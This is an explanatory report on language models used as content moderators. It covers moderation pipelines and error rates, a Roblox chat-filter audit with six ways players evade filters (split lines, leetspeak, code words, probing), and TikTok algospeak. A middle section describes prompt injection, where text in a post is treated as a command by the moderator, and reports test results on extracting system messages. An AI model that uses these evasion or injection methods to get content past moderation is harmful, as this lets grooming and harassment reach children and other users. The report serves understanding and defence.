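# Language Models as Content Moderators: How Users Evade Them and How the Moderator Itself Can Be Manipulated

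## How automated moderation works and where it can fail

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages break an online service's rules and what to do about them, such as removing them, showing them to fewer people or suspending the account. Large services receive far more messages than people could read, so software makes most of these decisions. Some of that software now uses large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM moderator is an LLM that judges users' content against a policy. It normally works inside a moderation pipeline, the sequence of filters, models and human reviewers that a message passes through before or after publication.

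Users adapt to whatever moderation methods a platform uses. Some respell words ("h4cker" for "hacker") or agree on euphemisms ("unalive" for "kill"). Others now address the model itself, hoping it will follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge or treat the text's claims as true.

### From word lists to language models

The oldest automated tools were spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known illegal files. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, dates the shift to AI to 2017, when Facebook described using it against violent extremist content. The larger expansion came in 2020, when the pandemic abruptly reduced the number of human moderators. York and McSherry call AI moderation "the new norm", but they write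 about automation in general and never mention LLMs. The best public evidence on who uses language models to enforce rules concerns one company.

That company is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 it announced that LLMs would give a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). In March 2026 Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The announcement does not use the term LLM, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. By June, Meta was saying that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). heise online's *Meta increasingly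 relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it trained on the decisions of human moderators while employing fewer and fewer of them.

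Evidence about other platforms is thinner. Bernard reports that TikTok said in August 2025 it would lay off moderators in favor of AI systems, but doesn't specify what kind of AI. Discord helped test an OpenAI moderation model before its release, which doesn't establish that Discord uses it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European legal nonprofit ECNL, found that most platforms adapt existing foundation models instead of building their own. If so, a weakness in one widely used model could affect several platforms at once.

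The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, opened a public consultation on the use of LLMs in content moderation on 1 October 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which opened the consultation, says that Meta and other companies are "actively moving toward deploying LLMs". The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and states that it is LLM-based. The Board expects benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better coverage of languages with little training data. It asks for comments on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how to route content and escalate it to people, and how to test and audit the systems.

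### One message through the pipeline

Suppose that an online game's forum forbids members to accuse one another of cheating, and a member posts "player two is a h4cker".

The first step is a rule-based filter, which compares the characters in a post with fixed word lists or text patterns written by people. If the list contains "hacker", a post with "h4cker" gets through because one character is different. The same filter would block "I saw a film about a hacker", which breaks no rule. The forum's staff can add the new spelling to the list, or they can add a normalization step before the filter that converts altered spellings and characters back to a standard form, here by turning the 4 into an a. Normalization can introduce errors, though, because in most messages a 4 is meant as a number.

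The next stage is a learned classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to score how likely a text is to break a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers build one. They collect thousands of examples, label each as safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the model to tell the two groups apart. The model is not given the policy itself, so what it learns about accusations of cheating comes from the wording of those examples, most of which probably spell "hacker" with an a rather than a substitute character.

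The spelling matters more than a human reader might expect because of a step called tokenization. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. The model works only with these numbers. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of character sequences that are frequent in ordinary text. A common word like "hacker" may be a single token, or two ("hack" and "er"). "h4cker" is rare, so it may be split into "h", "4" and "cker", though the exact split depends on the tokenizer. The input then lacks the number that the training examples tied to accusations of cheating, and the model has to recover the word from the fragments and the surrounding words. It often can. Leetspeak, the habit of replacing letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, is old and common online, so a large model was probably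 trained on many instances of "h4cker". A small classifier trained on tidy examples has less to go on, and a newly invented spelling is harder for both.

The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the forum sets the threshold above which a post is removed. Suppose the post would score 0.93 with the ordinary spelling but scores 0.58 with the altered one (both figures are invented). With a single threshold of 0.8, the post stays up. Many pipelines use two thresholds instead. The forum might remove everything above 0.8, publish everything below 0.4, and send the rest to a slower, more careful stage.

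The slower stage of this pipeline is an LLM moderator, which receives the forum's written rule together with the post. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions, and the post in the user message, where a chatbot would receive a question. The model can output a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the number of the broken rule and a short rationale. In this example, it may well recognize "h4cker", connect it with "player two" and return a violation. Unlike a word list, it should also distinguish this post from "I want to be a h4cker when I grow up" and return no violation for the latter.

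Cases that remain unclear go to a human reviewer, who can read "h4cker" at a glance but is slow and expensive, and risks psychological harm from worse material. People also handle appeals. Meta says it will keep human reviewers for its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

OpenAI says its reasoning-based moderator, Safety Reasoner, is too slow and uses too much compute to run on all content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers therefore first select the content it should check. Safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This arrangement is a cascade, in which later filters receive only what earlier ones pass on. If the small classifier forwards 90 of every 100 violating messages and the LLM catches 90% of those, the pipeline catches 81. If the classifier had scored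 the forum post at 0.2, the post would not have reached the LLM, and the LLM's ability to read leetspeak would not have helped.

In early 2025, TechRound reports, Meta's LLMs were already removing posts from human review queues when they classified them as harmless with high confidence. This saves a lot of work as long as confidence tracks correctness. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on two models, Jev and Laya, which accept written rules but return a fixed choice with a confidence value instead of free text. The paper measured how many decisions had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how accurate those decisions were. Jev's confidence was useful for selective review in several settings, though it was not consistently calibrated (a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.8). Laya's was less useful for telling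 right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors are the worst kind for such a pipeline because they skip the human review that would have caught them.

### Counting the errors

A moderator can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a violating message that it passes, and a false positive is a permitted message that it flags. Suppose the forum receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 break a rule, and its filter flags 250:

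| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 150 | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Permitted | 100 (false positives) | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that violate the rules, here 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of violating messages that the filter flags, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67% in this case. Accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose because a filter that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time, almost as often as this filter, which is right 98.5% of the time.

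If 60 of the 150 people whose messages the filter caught learn a spelling that it misses, recall drops from 75% to 45%. Precision also drops, from 60% to 47%, because the filter still wrongly flags the same 100 permitted messages while making fewer correct flags. The forum can lower its threshold to catch some of the missed messages, but it will then flag more harmless ones, so evasion also affects people who were not trying to evade the filter.

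Companies seldom publish figures in this form. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, the company removed less than 0.1% incorrectly. Meta presents this as data on "enforcement precision", but the percentage is of all content, not of removed content. The forum's filter would score 1% on this measure (100 out of 10,000), even though two in every five of its flags are wrong. Even 0.1% can be a large number of posts, such as 200 million out of 200 billion.

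*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes Guardian interviews in which Meta employees said the company's newer AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all languages can improve while some languages get worse. Meta's statement doesn't break the results down by language or give the rate of wrongful removals or missed violations.

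### Three kinds of LLM moderator

The simplest way to make an LLM moderator is to take a general-purpose model and put the policy in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Dave Willner, who once led trust and safety at OpenAI, recommends including the policy document with every decision. Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* reports his reasoning that this keeps the model grounded in the text and makes it less likely to invent rules. A platform can then change its policy by editing a document, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining. But results can shift with the phrasing of the prompt, a problem Mazzoni and Failla note in earlier work on the method.

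A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers often place one around a chatbot to check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's guide names Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and RoGuard (from Meta, Google and Roblox) and describes them as having built-in definitions of "unsafe" and fixed categories. Such categories suit the games forum poorly, since a list of violence, hate and sexual content doesn't cover accusing player two of cheating. However, Mazzoni and Failla point out that Llama Guard takes its list of categories in the prompt, so OpenAI's distinction between guard models and policy-reading models isn't entirely sharp.

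Policy-reading models are trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes with freely downloadable weights. OpenAI developed its approach on Safety Reasoner, a model it rewarded during training for matching the judgments of human experts. An earlier example is CoPE, which *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) lists as an open-source moderation model from Stanford.

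The gain from such training depends on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it derives from. On an older moderation dataset, measured by ordinary F1 score, the gap was much smaller, at 82.9% to 80.4%. OpenAI also acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. These benchmarks are all static, meaning that their test texts are fixed. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the moderator's decision, revises the message and tries again, which is closer to what a determined user does.

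### Hiding the meaning, or changing the judge

Evasion means writing a message so that the moderator misses its meaning. Each stage of moderation works as usual, but it misreads the text. One method is obfuscation, changing how a message is written so that people still understand it but a filter does not flag it, as with "h4cker". Another is algospeak, the coded words and euphemisms that people adopt to avoid real or imagined automated moderation. Normalization does not change "unalive" because its spelling is already regular, so the moderator has to have learned what the word means.

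How well current systems handle coded language is disputed. Meta says its new systems can adapt to rapidly changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, answered that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish its test results. Meta's announcement includes early results on scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and account takeovers, but none on coded language.

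The other failure is manipulation, in which the message changes how the moderator does its job. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside the material it is judging as an instruction. A word list is not vulnerable to this because it does not follow instructions. An LLM moderator receives the policy and the post as one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show which part came from the operator and which from the user, but only training makes the model give the operator's part priority. Engineers cannot simply stop the post from affecting the output, because the moderator's decision has to depend on what the post contains. The model must instead learn to treat the post as evidence and never as a command, and this learned behavior can fail.

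In a related OpenAI test, the system message forbade the model to produce a certain phrase unless a secret condition held, and the user message tried to get the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the general models they came from. The training that made them better moderators was accompanied by weaker resistance to conflicting instructions on this test, and OpenAI says it does not yet understand why. However, the larger model did much better than the general model it came from on a test of whether users could extract the system message. Both tests imitate a chat rather than moderation, and a model told to return a 0 or a 1 might resist manipulation better or worse.

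OpenAI argues that this matters less for gpt-oss-safeguard because end users are not supposed to talk to it. That seems to understate the risk. OpenAI's own guide recommends putting the post in the user message, so the model still reads text written by a stranger with an interest in the verdict.

The Oversight Board's consultation lists bias, hallucination, coded language and crisis situations among the risks of LLMs. It does not list posts that manipulate the model, though they could come up under its question about testing and audits. The omission matters because a remedy for evasion may do nothing against manipulation. Normalization, more recent training examples and a more capable model all help a moderator recover hidden meaning. But a more capable model will also understand instructions hidden in a post, including oddly spelled ones that a weaker model would have treated as noise.

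Some messages fall between evading the moderator and manipulating it. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Board that people use humor and disclaimers to get hateful posts past moderation. A disclaimer gives the moderator a reason, sometimes a true one, to read the rest of the post more charitably, without disguising any words or giving the moderator instructions.

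## Roblox: what two million chat messages show about evasion

Roblox is an online platform where people build games and play one another's, and many of its users are children. In July 2025, the company reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day (Roblox, 2025). Software checks each message before other players see it and covers whatever it flags with hash marks. In May 2026, Kaushik and colleagues, from the University of Arizona and Arizona State University, published the first large independent audit of this filter. They examined evasion by ordinary players who had just seen the filter block something they wanted to say, whereas in many studies researchers alter texts themselves to see what a filter will miss.

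At the time of the audit, Roblox's filter combined rules with small learned classifiers, each trained for one kind of violation, and was not an LLM moderator. Roblox began sending doubtful messages to much larger models only in March 2026. The audit is still relevant to LLM moderators because some of the evasion methods it describes would work against any model that reads messages one at a time.

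### Reading chat from video

Roblox gives outsiders no way to download chat, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, so the auditors joined public servers, recorded the screen and transcribed the chat window with text recognition software. They recorded 336 hours in 2024 and 2025, in four popular games open to players from the age of 9 or 13, and collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users.

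Two million messages were too many to read, so the auditors split them into 50-line conversations and had a language model screen them. They used gpt-oss-120b, the general OpenAI model behind gpt-oss-safeguard, and ran it on their own machines so that children's messages would not go to an outside company. To test the model, two people labeled 2,000 randomly chosen conversations by hand. The auditors excluded 33 that were not in English, which left 287 unsafe conversations and 1,680 safe ones. The model flagged about 205 of the unsafe conversations, a recall of 71%. It also flagged roughly 440 safe ones, so its precision was only 31%.

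The scoring explains part of that low precision. The model chose among four labels, from "absolutely safe" to "absolutely unsafe", and for this test the auditors counted everything except "absolutely safe" as a flag, even "possibly safe". In the main analysis they kept only the conversations labeled "absolutely unsafe", 5,208 of about 36,900. False alarms there mostly took up the auditors' time, because they read a selection of 440 themselves and confirmed 322, or 73%.

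The missed conversations are a bigger problem because nobody read them. The main analysis also dropped the two intermediate labels, so it probably caught less than 71% of the unsafe conversations. The auditors therefore call their results a lower bound. This is accurate for the range of harms they found, which can only grow as people read more, but less so for the model's raw counts, since about a quarter of the flagged conversations that people checked were false alarms.

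The hand-labeled sample gives a better idea of how much gets through. Nearly 15% of its conversations were unsafe. But each conversation has 50 lines, so if every unsafe conversation contained just one unsafe message, only about 0.3% of messages would be unsafe.

The auditors could not calculate the filter's recall, the share of violating messages it catches, because hash marks hide what the caught messages said. Roblox has the data to calculate it but has published a different figure. It says that from February to December 2024 it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content that users uploaded, a percentage that leaves out any violations the filter missed.

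### What got past the filter

The auditors sorted the flagged conversations by the kind of harm the model had described. A conversation could fall into several categories.

| Category | Conversations flagged by the model | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 1,425 | 32 of 40 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 51 of 60 |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 54 of 80 |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 39 of 80 |
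| Threats and violence | 923 | 49 of 60 |
| Hate speech | 273 | 29 of 40 |
| Self-harm | 192 | 14 of 20 |
| Requests for personal information | 91 | 17 of 20 |
| Invitations to move to another platform | 40 | 37 of 40 |

Grooming, which means building a child's trust in order to exploit them, had the most confirmed cases in the reviewed sample, and Help Net Security reports it as the most common pattern there. But the auditors read each category until they stopped finding new patterns, so they read more where the conversations were more varied. If the confirmed share in each category held for all its flagged conversations, there would be about 1,150 cases of bullying, 1,140 of profanity and 850 of grooming. These are rough estimates from small samples, but the filter still seems to have let through hundreds of conversations with signs of grooming in 336 hours of public chat.

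The filter usually masked common swear words. Sometimes it masked a whole phrase, which the auditors take as a sign that it did more than look up words. The filter did worse when harm built up over several lines of ordinary language. A player who asks for someone's username on a video app may just want to watch their videos, and often only the rest of the conversation shows whether the player has another motive.

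The auditors' standard was also broader in places than a platform's rules might be. Their prompt told the model to put mild swearing without harmful context in the most unsafe category, along with any talk about being gay or lesbian. Readers later removed many false alarms, but some doubtful cases remain. For example, the audit lists under self-harm a phrase that a player might well shout when their character is losing.

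The sample probably also makes the filter look better than it is, because the auditors studied only English and their prompt told the model to treat other languages as safe. Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chat, but that its tools for Arabic remain inadequate. The sample also leaves out private servers, where strangers are less likely to be watching. The recordings predate a change in who can chat. By April 2026, according to S&P Global, users who refused an age check could not communicate on the platform at all.

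### Six ways around a filter

To study evasion, the auditors looked for messages that the filter had masked and read what the same users wrote before and after them. They concentrated on accounts with at least seven masked messages and stopped after reading 12,612 messages from 94 users, when further accounts revealed no new techniques. The auditors could learn from this sample how people evade the filter, but not how many do, because they picked users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked.

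The researchers found six patterns of evasion, and the forum that bans accusations of cheating provides a harmless way to illustrate them. The most common was splitting a message over several lines. A player whose accusation was replaced by hash marks might send "player two is a" and then the last word in two pieces. Other players can easily read the message because the lines appear one below the other.

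Some users reworded the message, for example by reordering the sentence or writing digits as words. Others kept the word but changed its spelling by dropping letters, spelling it phonetically or adding stray punctuation. The auditors count leetspeak as a separate pattern. Other users replaced the term with a code word, either an abbreviation or a substitute, which in this sample always stood for a swear word or insult. The auditors call open trial and error "probing". One player who wanted to name another chat app tried several versions, complained about the masking and finally described the name instead of writing it.

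How much trouble each pattern causes depends on what the filter reads:

| Pattern | Does it defeat an exact word list? | Does it defeat any filter that reads one message at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting over lines | Yes | Yes, if each line is harmless by itself |
| Rewording | Yes, if no listed word remains | No, if the new message still carries the whole meaning |
| Altered spelling | Yes, until staff add that spelling | No, a good enough model can recover the word |
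| Leetspeak | Yes, until staff add that spelling | No, for the same reason |
| Code words | Yes, until staff learn the word | Sometimes, if only earlier lines make the meaning clear |
| Probing | Yes, once one version gets through | Often, because the filter never sees the series of attempts |

A message disguised with leetspeak or deliberate misspellings still contains everything needed to understand it, but each part of a split message does not. Even a far more capable model would pass "player two is a" if it couldn't see the next line, and it would be right to, because those words alone break no rule.

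Roblox's filters had little of that context. In The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025), the company's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, says they tend to focus on "a single line of text" or just a few lines. A few lines would be enough to catch some split messages, at least when other players' chat does not separate the pieces. In live chat, though, everyone has already seen the earlier pieces by the time the last one completes the message. The filter can mask that last piece, but readers may be able to guess it.

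Leetspeak is much older than Roblox. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) gives two accounts of its origin. In one, early hackers respelled words to keep their material out of keyword searches. In the other, it began on bulletin board systems, the forerunners of today's forums, as a way around censorship. The leetspeak the auditors quote from Roblox is mild, usually one or two substitutions in a word that is still easy to read.

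Some of the apparent leetspeak may be accidental. One of the audit's examples has a 5 in place of the S in "chats", a word players have little reason to disguise, and text recognition software often confuses those two characters. The same software sometimes misread Roblox's hash marks as the letter H or the digit 4. Many players are also children who are still learning to spell. An odd spelling is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless it comes right after a masked version of the same message, as it does in the audit's better examples.

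### What the hash marks give away

When a filter masks a message, the sender learns that something was flagged, and partial masking also shows which part. If the forum's player sees "player two is a" followed by hash marks, they only need to change the last word and can try again within seconds. Visible masking therefore lets anyone run the kind of adaptive test described in the previous section, and attackers can automate it.

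Partial masking can also fail because other players see the rest of the sentence and can often work out the missing word, especially if the next message gives a hint. The insult then still reaches its target, even though the filter correctly detected the violation.

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) says the marks help users understand when something they type is not allowed, and many players presumably don't know the rules. In the company's experiments, adding warnings and time-outs to text chat reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. That figure is ambiguous by itself, because players who learn to evade the filter also have fewer messages filtered. But penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%. Those reports come from other players, who can read altered spellings like "h4cker", so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

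Evidence from Facebook suggests that hiding messages without telling the sender would give up a useful effect. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that after software deleted a comment and notified its author, that person needed fewer interventions later, even if they had broken the rules before. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) point out in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that hiding comments without a notice had no significant effect on the people who wrote them. Here too, though, a drop in interventions could partly reflect better evasion.

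Grüning and Katsaros ran two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, members whose feeds hid offensive content saw 95% fewer offensive posts but wrote roughly as many as members who saw everything. The experiment changed what people read, so it doesn't show how people respond when a platform hides their own posts without telling them. It does suggest that quietly hiding offensive posts from readers won't by itself make them more polite.

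Silent masking would also confuse players who had done nothing wrong, because they wouldn't know why nobody in the game answered them. Roblox has instead made its filtering more visible. Since March 2026 it has replaced some profanity with milder wording and notified everyone in the chat when it does so, which means the sender still learns what the filter caught.

### The same few accounts

A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages in the recordings, and the ones the auditors studied kept looking for ways around the filter. The auditors infer that Roblox judges messages largely without regard to the sender's history. They also write that a few users are responsible for most of the harmful content, but they counted masked messages, and the harmful messages that the filter missed might be spread differently across users. Part of the concentration could arise because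 users who chat more have more chances to trip the filter.

A recording of public chat also can't show what happens to an account afterward. According to Roblox's *Safety tools & policies*, repeated attempts to send forbidden messages lead to a warning, and further violations lead to temporary blocks, suspensions or bans. Some of the 94 users may have lost access soon after the recording ended. The audit gives good reason to think that the masking step made little use of a player's record, but it doesn't establish that Roblox ignored the record altogether.

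Since late 2024, Roblox has used message history to look for signs of child endangerment that build up over time. Its Sentinel system converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning (Roblox, 2025). It then compares the embedding with two collections of examples, one of ordinary chat from users with clean records and one of conversations that moderators had removed for endangering children. Messages closer to the second collection get higher risk scores.

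The system then examines how a user's scores are distributed. In an invented example, one player sends 100 messages that all score 0.10, while another sends 95 that score 0.06 and five that score 0.86. Both average 0.10, but only the second has a few messages that stand out. Sentinel measures this lopsidedness, called skewness, and corrects for the number of messages so that players don't look dangerous merely because they talk a lot. Trained analysts review the cases it flags. In the first half of 2025, it helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases.

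Sentinel looks for one kind of serious harm and sends suspicious patterns to investigators, so it would not stop the player from the forum from calling someone a hacker across three messages. The chat filter has to decide within milliseconds whether to show a line, and the most useful history for that decision may be the last few lines and who wrote them.

Earlier work on game chat supports this. Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023), in *ToxBuster*, trained a small language model on 194,000 lines from two Ubisoft games. It reached 83% precision and 84% recall, and its recall was 57 percentage points higher than that of the best existing system in their comparison. They attribute the gain to including past chat and information about each line. A follow-up, *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023), found that the most useful information about a line was the player's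 identity, ahead of whether the line was addressed to the player's own team or to everyone. Identity helped because the model could use it to link lines from the same person, which a filter must do to reassemble a split message.

A filter that reread the previous nine lines along with each new one would have to process about ten times as much text, and in 2025 Roblox's text filters were already handling more than 750,000 requests a second. The auditors suggest reserving a slower model that reads longer stretches of conversation, possibly with human help, for users whose masked messages exceed some threshold. They would also carry each user's record of masked messages from one game to the next, so that a player blocked in one would face stricter moderation in others. Because so few accounts produce most of the masked messages, the extra computation might be manageable.

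The threshold has to be set carefully, however, because a filter that wrongly masks harmless slang will do so every time a player uses it, and a simple count would make that player look like a repeat offender. Counting masks per hundred messages would be fairer to talkative players but wouldn't help those whose ordinary words the filter wrongly masks. Someone would have to check a sample of the masked messages before the count triggered anything more serious than a closer look.

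Closer scrutiny may matter most for users whom penalties don't deter. Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two experiments with nearly 800,000 Roblox users aged 13 or older who had broken rules on harassment, bullying or scams. Extending a first suspension from an hour to a day reduced reoffending by 13% among users with one violation, but by only 4% among frequent violators. The benefit lasted at least three weeks and then faded.

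## Euphemisms on TikTok and the need to be understood

The code words in the Roblox recordings stood for swear words and insults. TikTok users have developed a much larger set of substitutes, many of which are ordinary words. "Accountant", for instance, can mean a sex worker. Like "unalive", it isn't an altered spelling that normalization could restore. But it also has an everyday meaning, so even a moderator that recognizes the code word has to use the rest of the post to determine whether it refers to an actual accountant.

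### Who uses algospeak

The word "algospeak" appeared around 2021, and newspapers popularized it the following year. Some of the vocabulary is older. In the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a linguist notes that "accountant" had its second meaning before TikTok existed and spread to new communities through TikTok. Many coded terms are popular only briefly, but "unalive" has lasted. In *We are going to kill “unalive”* (2026), the blogger Anil Dash reports that he now hears people say it aloud.

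Many users want to talk about suicide, sex or health but fear that the platform will hide their posts or penalize their accounts. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which deals with information on safer drug use, describes algospeak as a form of resistance to moderation that people consider unjust. The fear has some basis, since sensitive filters do block legitimate speech, but users rarely know whether a particular word could trigger them.

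TikTok, Meta and YouTube told the BBC that they keep no lists of banned words. The BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that in August 2025 thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were hiding news of the protests. The code phrase made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on it, and their popularity convinced people that the censorship was real. Platforms do sometimes limit whole subjects, as Meta openly did when it reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025.

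Belief in moderation can be enough to sustain such habits. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examines 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. About 80% of the creators replaced Chinese characters in their captions with Latin letters. They respelled words for the same reason that others use euphemisms. They left the narration unchanged, so the respellings could only evade a filter that checks captions but not audio. Zhao concludes that beliefs about moderation shape the practice more than moderation itself does. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because Zhao inferred which words are sensitive from two commercial text checkers and had no record of what Douyin removed.

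Groups that spread hate use coded language too. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe read comments under one Daily Mail video on TikTok about Elon Musk's gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments by late January 2025. The comments included open praise for Musk as well as emojis, numbers and symbols that refer to neo-Nazi ideas, and some commenters explained to others how to use them. The study can't measure how common such codes are across TikTok, because it covers only one video, chosen for its huge audience.

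Moderators can't tell from the vocabulary which kind of user is writing. "Unalive" can appear in a plea for help, a news report or a threat. Euphemisms can also interfere with protections that users want. According to *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms*, TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram offered help resources to people who searched for common mental health terms, but coded terms bypassed their moderation. Dash points out that euphemisms also get past the filters people set up to avoid distressing subjects.

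### Decoding a term and noticing one

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did well in an early test of whether language models know these conventions. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) took 70 terms that other researchers had collected in June 2022 and checked with 19 TikTok creators. They dropped one without a clear meaning and asked GPT-4 what the others stood for. It got 79.4% right, including all 17 terms with unfamiliar spellings, such as symbols for letters, but only five of the seven ordinary words with a second meaning. When they gave it a sentence using each term it had missed, the total rose to 98.5%. The one term it still missed was an ordinary word.

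This task was much easier than moderation, where a post arrives with no hint that any word in it is unusual. Each prompt stated that the term was disguised and what kind of disguise to expect, and Fillies and Paschke had refined the prompts until GPT-4 got more than half of each class right. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned the terms from the 2022 press coverage.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) tested newer models on this harder task. Two annotators marked every coded expression in 2,000 English posts (1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a mostly text-based social network). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 then had to decide which posts contained one and identify the words. With four examples and no other guidance, they judged between 78.5% and 82.2% of the posts correctly.

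The next prompt included a taxonomy that sorts coded language into 11 classes and 33 subtypes by how a reader gets from the visible expression back to the meaning, regardless of topic or the writer's intent. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.3%, but Sonnet 4.6 gained only one point. Older taxonomies helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, the seven classes from Fillies and Paschke raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about one point and slightly lowered Sonnet's. A short list of mechanisms may lead a model to overlook anything not on it.

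For four of the classes, GPT-5.4 recognized the following shares of posts as coded:

| How the writer hides the meaning | No taxonomy | With the new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered letters or symbols | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | 65% | 76% |
| Description that avoids the term | 65% | 76% |
| Existing word or sign with a new meaning | 56% | 71% |

Firoozfar and colleagues warn that these classes come from their own taxonomy, so the gains may look larger than they would under a neutral classification. But the gap between altered letters and reassigned words appears in both columns. The taxonomy also led GPT-5.4 to flag more expressions. It found 62% of the individual coded expressions instead of 48%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%.

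Coded posts made up 44.8% of this test set, partly because the researchers had searched for likely terms. The share can be much smaller in ordinary text. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps, where some customers hide complaints in apparently friendly text. In the title's example, *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like *bao chi* ("newspaper eat") when said quickly. Users on Chinese platforms use similar homophones to evade moderators. The study found 19 coded reviews among 5,391 reviews of American restaurants, or 0.35%.

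They then assembled 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and tested five models on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score, with 77% precision and 79% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At the same rates, out of 10,000 restaurant reviews in general, it would catch about 28 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 310 others. The real number of wrong flags could be lower, since some of the uncoded reviews were included only because they resembled coded ones. Newer models haven't solved the problem. When Firoozfar and colleagues tried their three models on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded, accuracy with the taxonomy ranged from 63% for DeepSeek V4 to 81% for Sonnet 4.6.

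A detector like this can flag posts for closer reading, but it shouldn't remove them. Most of its flags could be wrong, and even a correct one shows only that the writer hid something, which may not break any rule.

### How much disguise readers can follow

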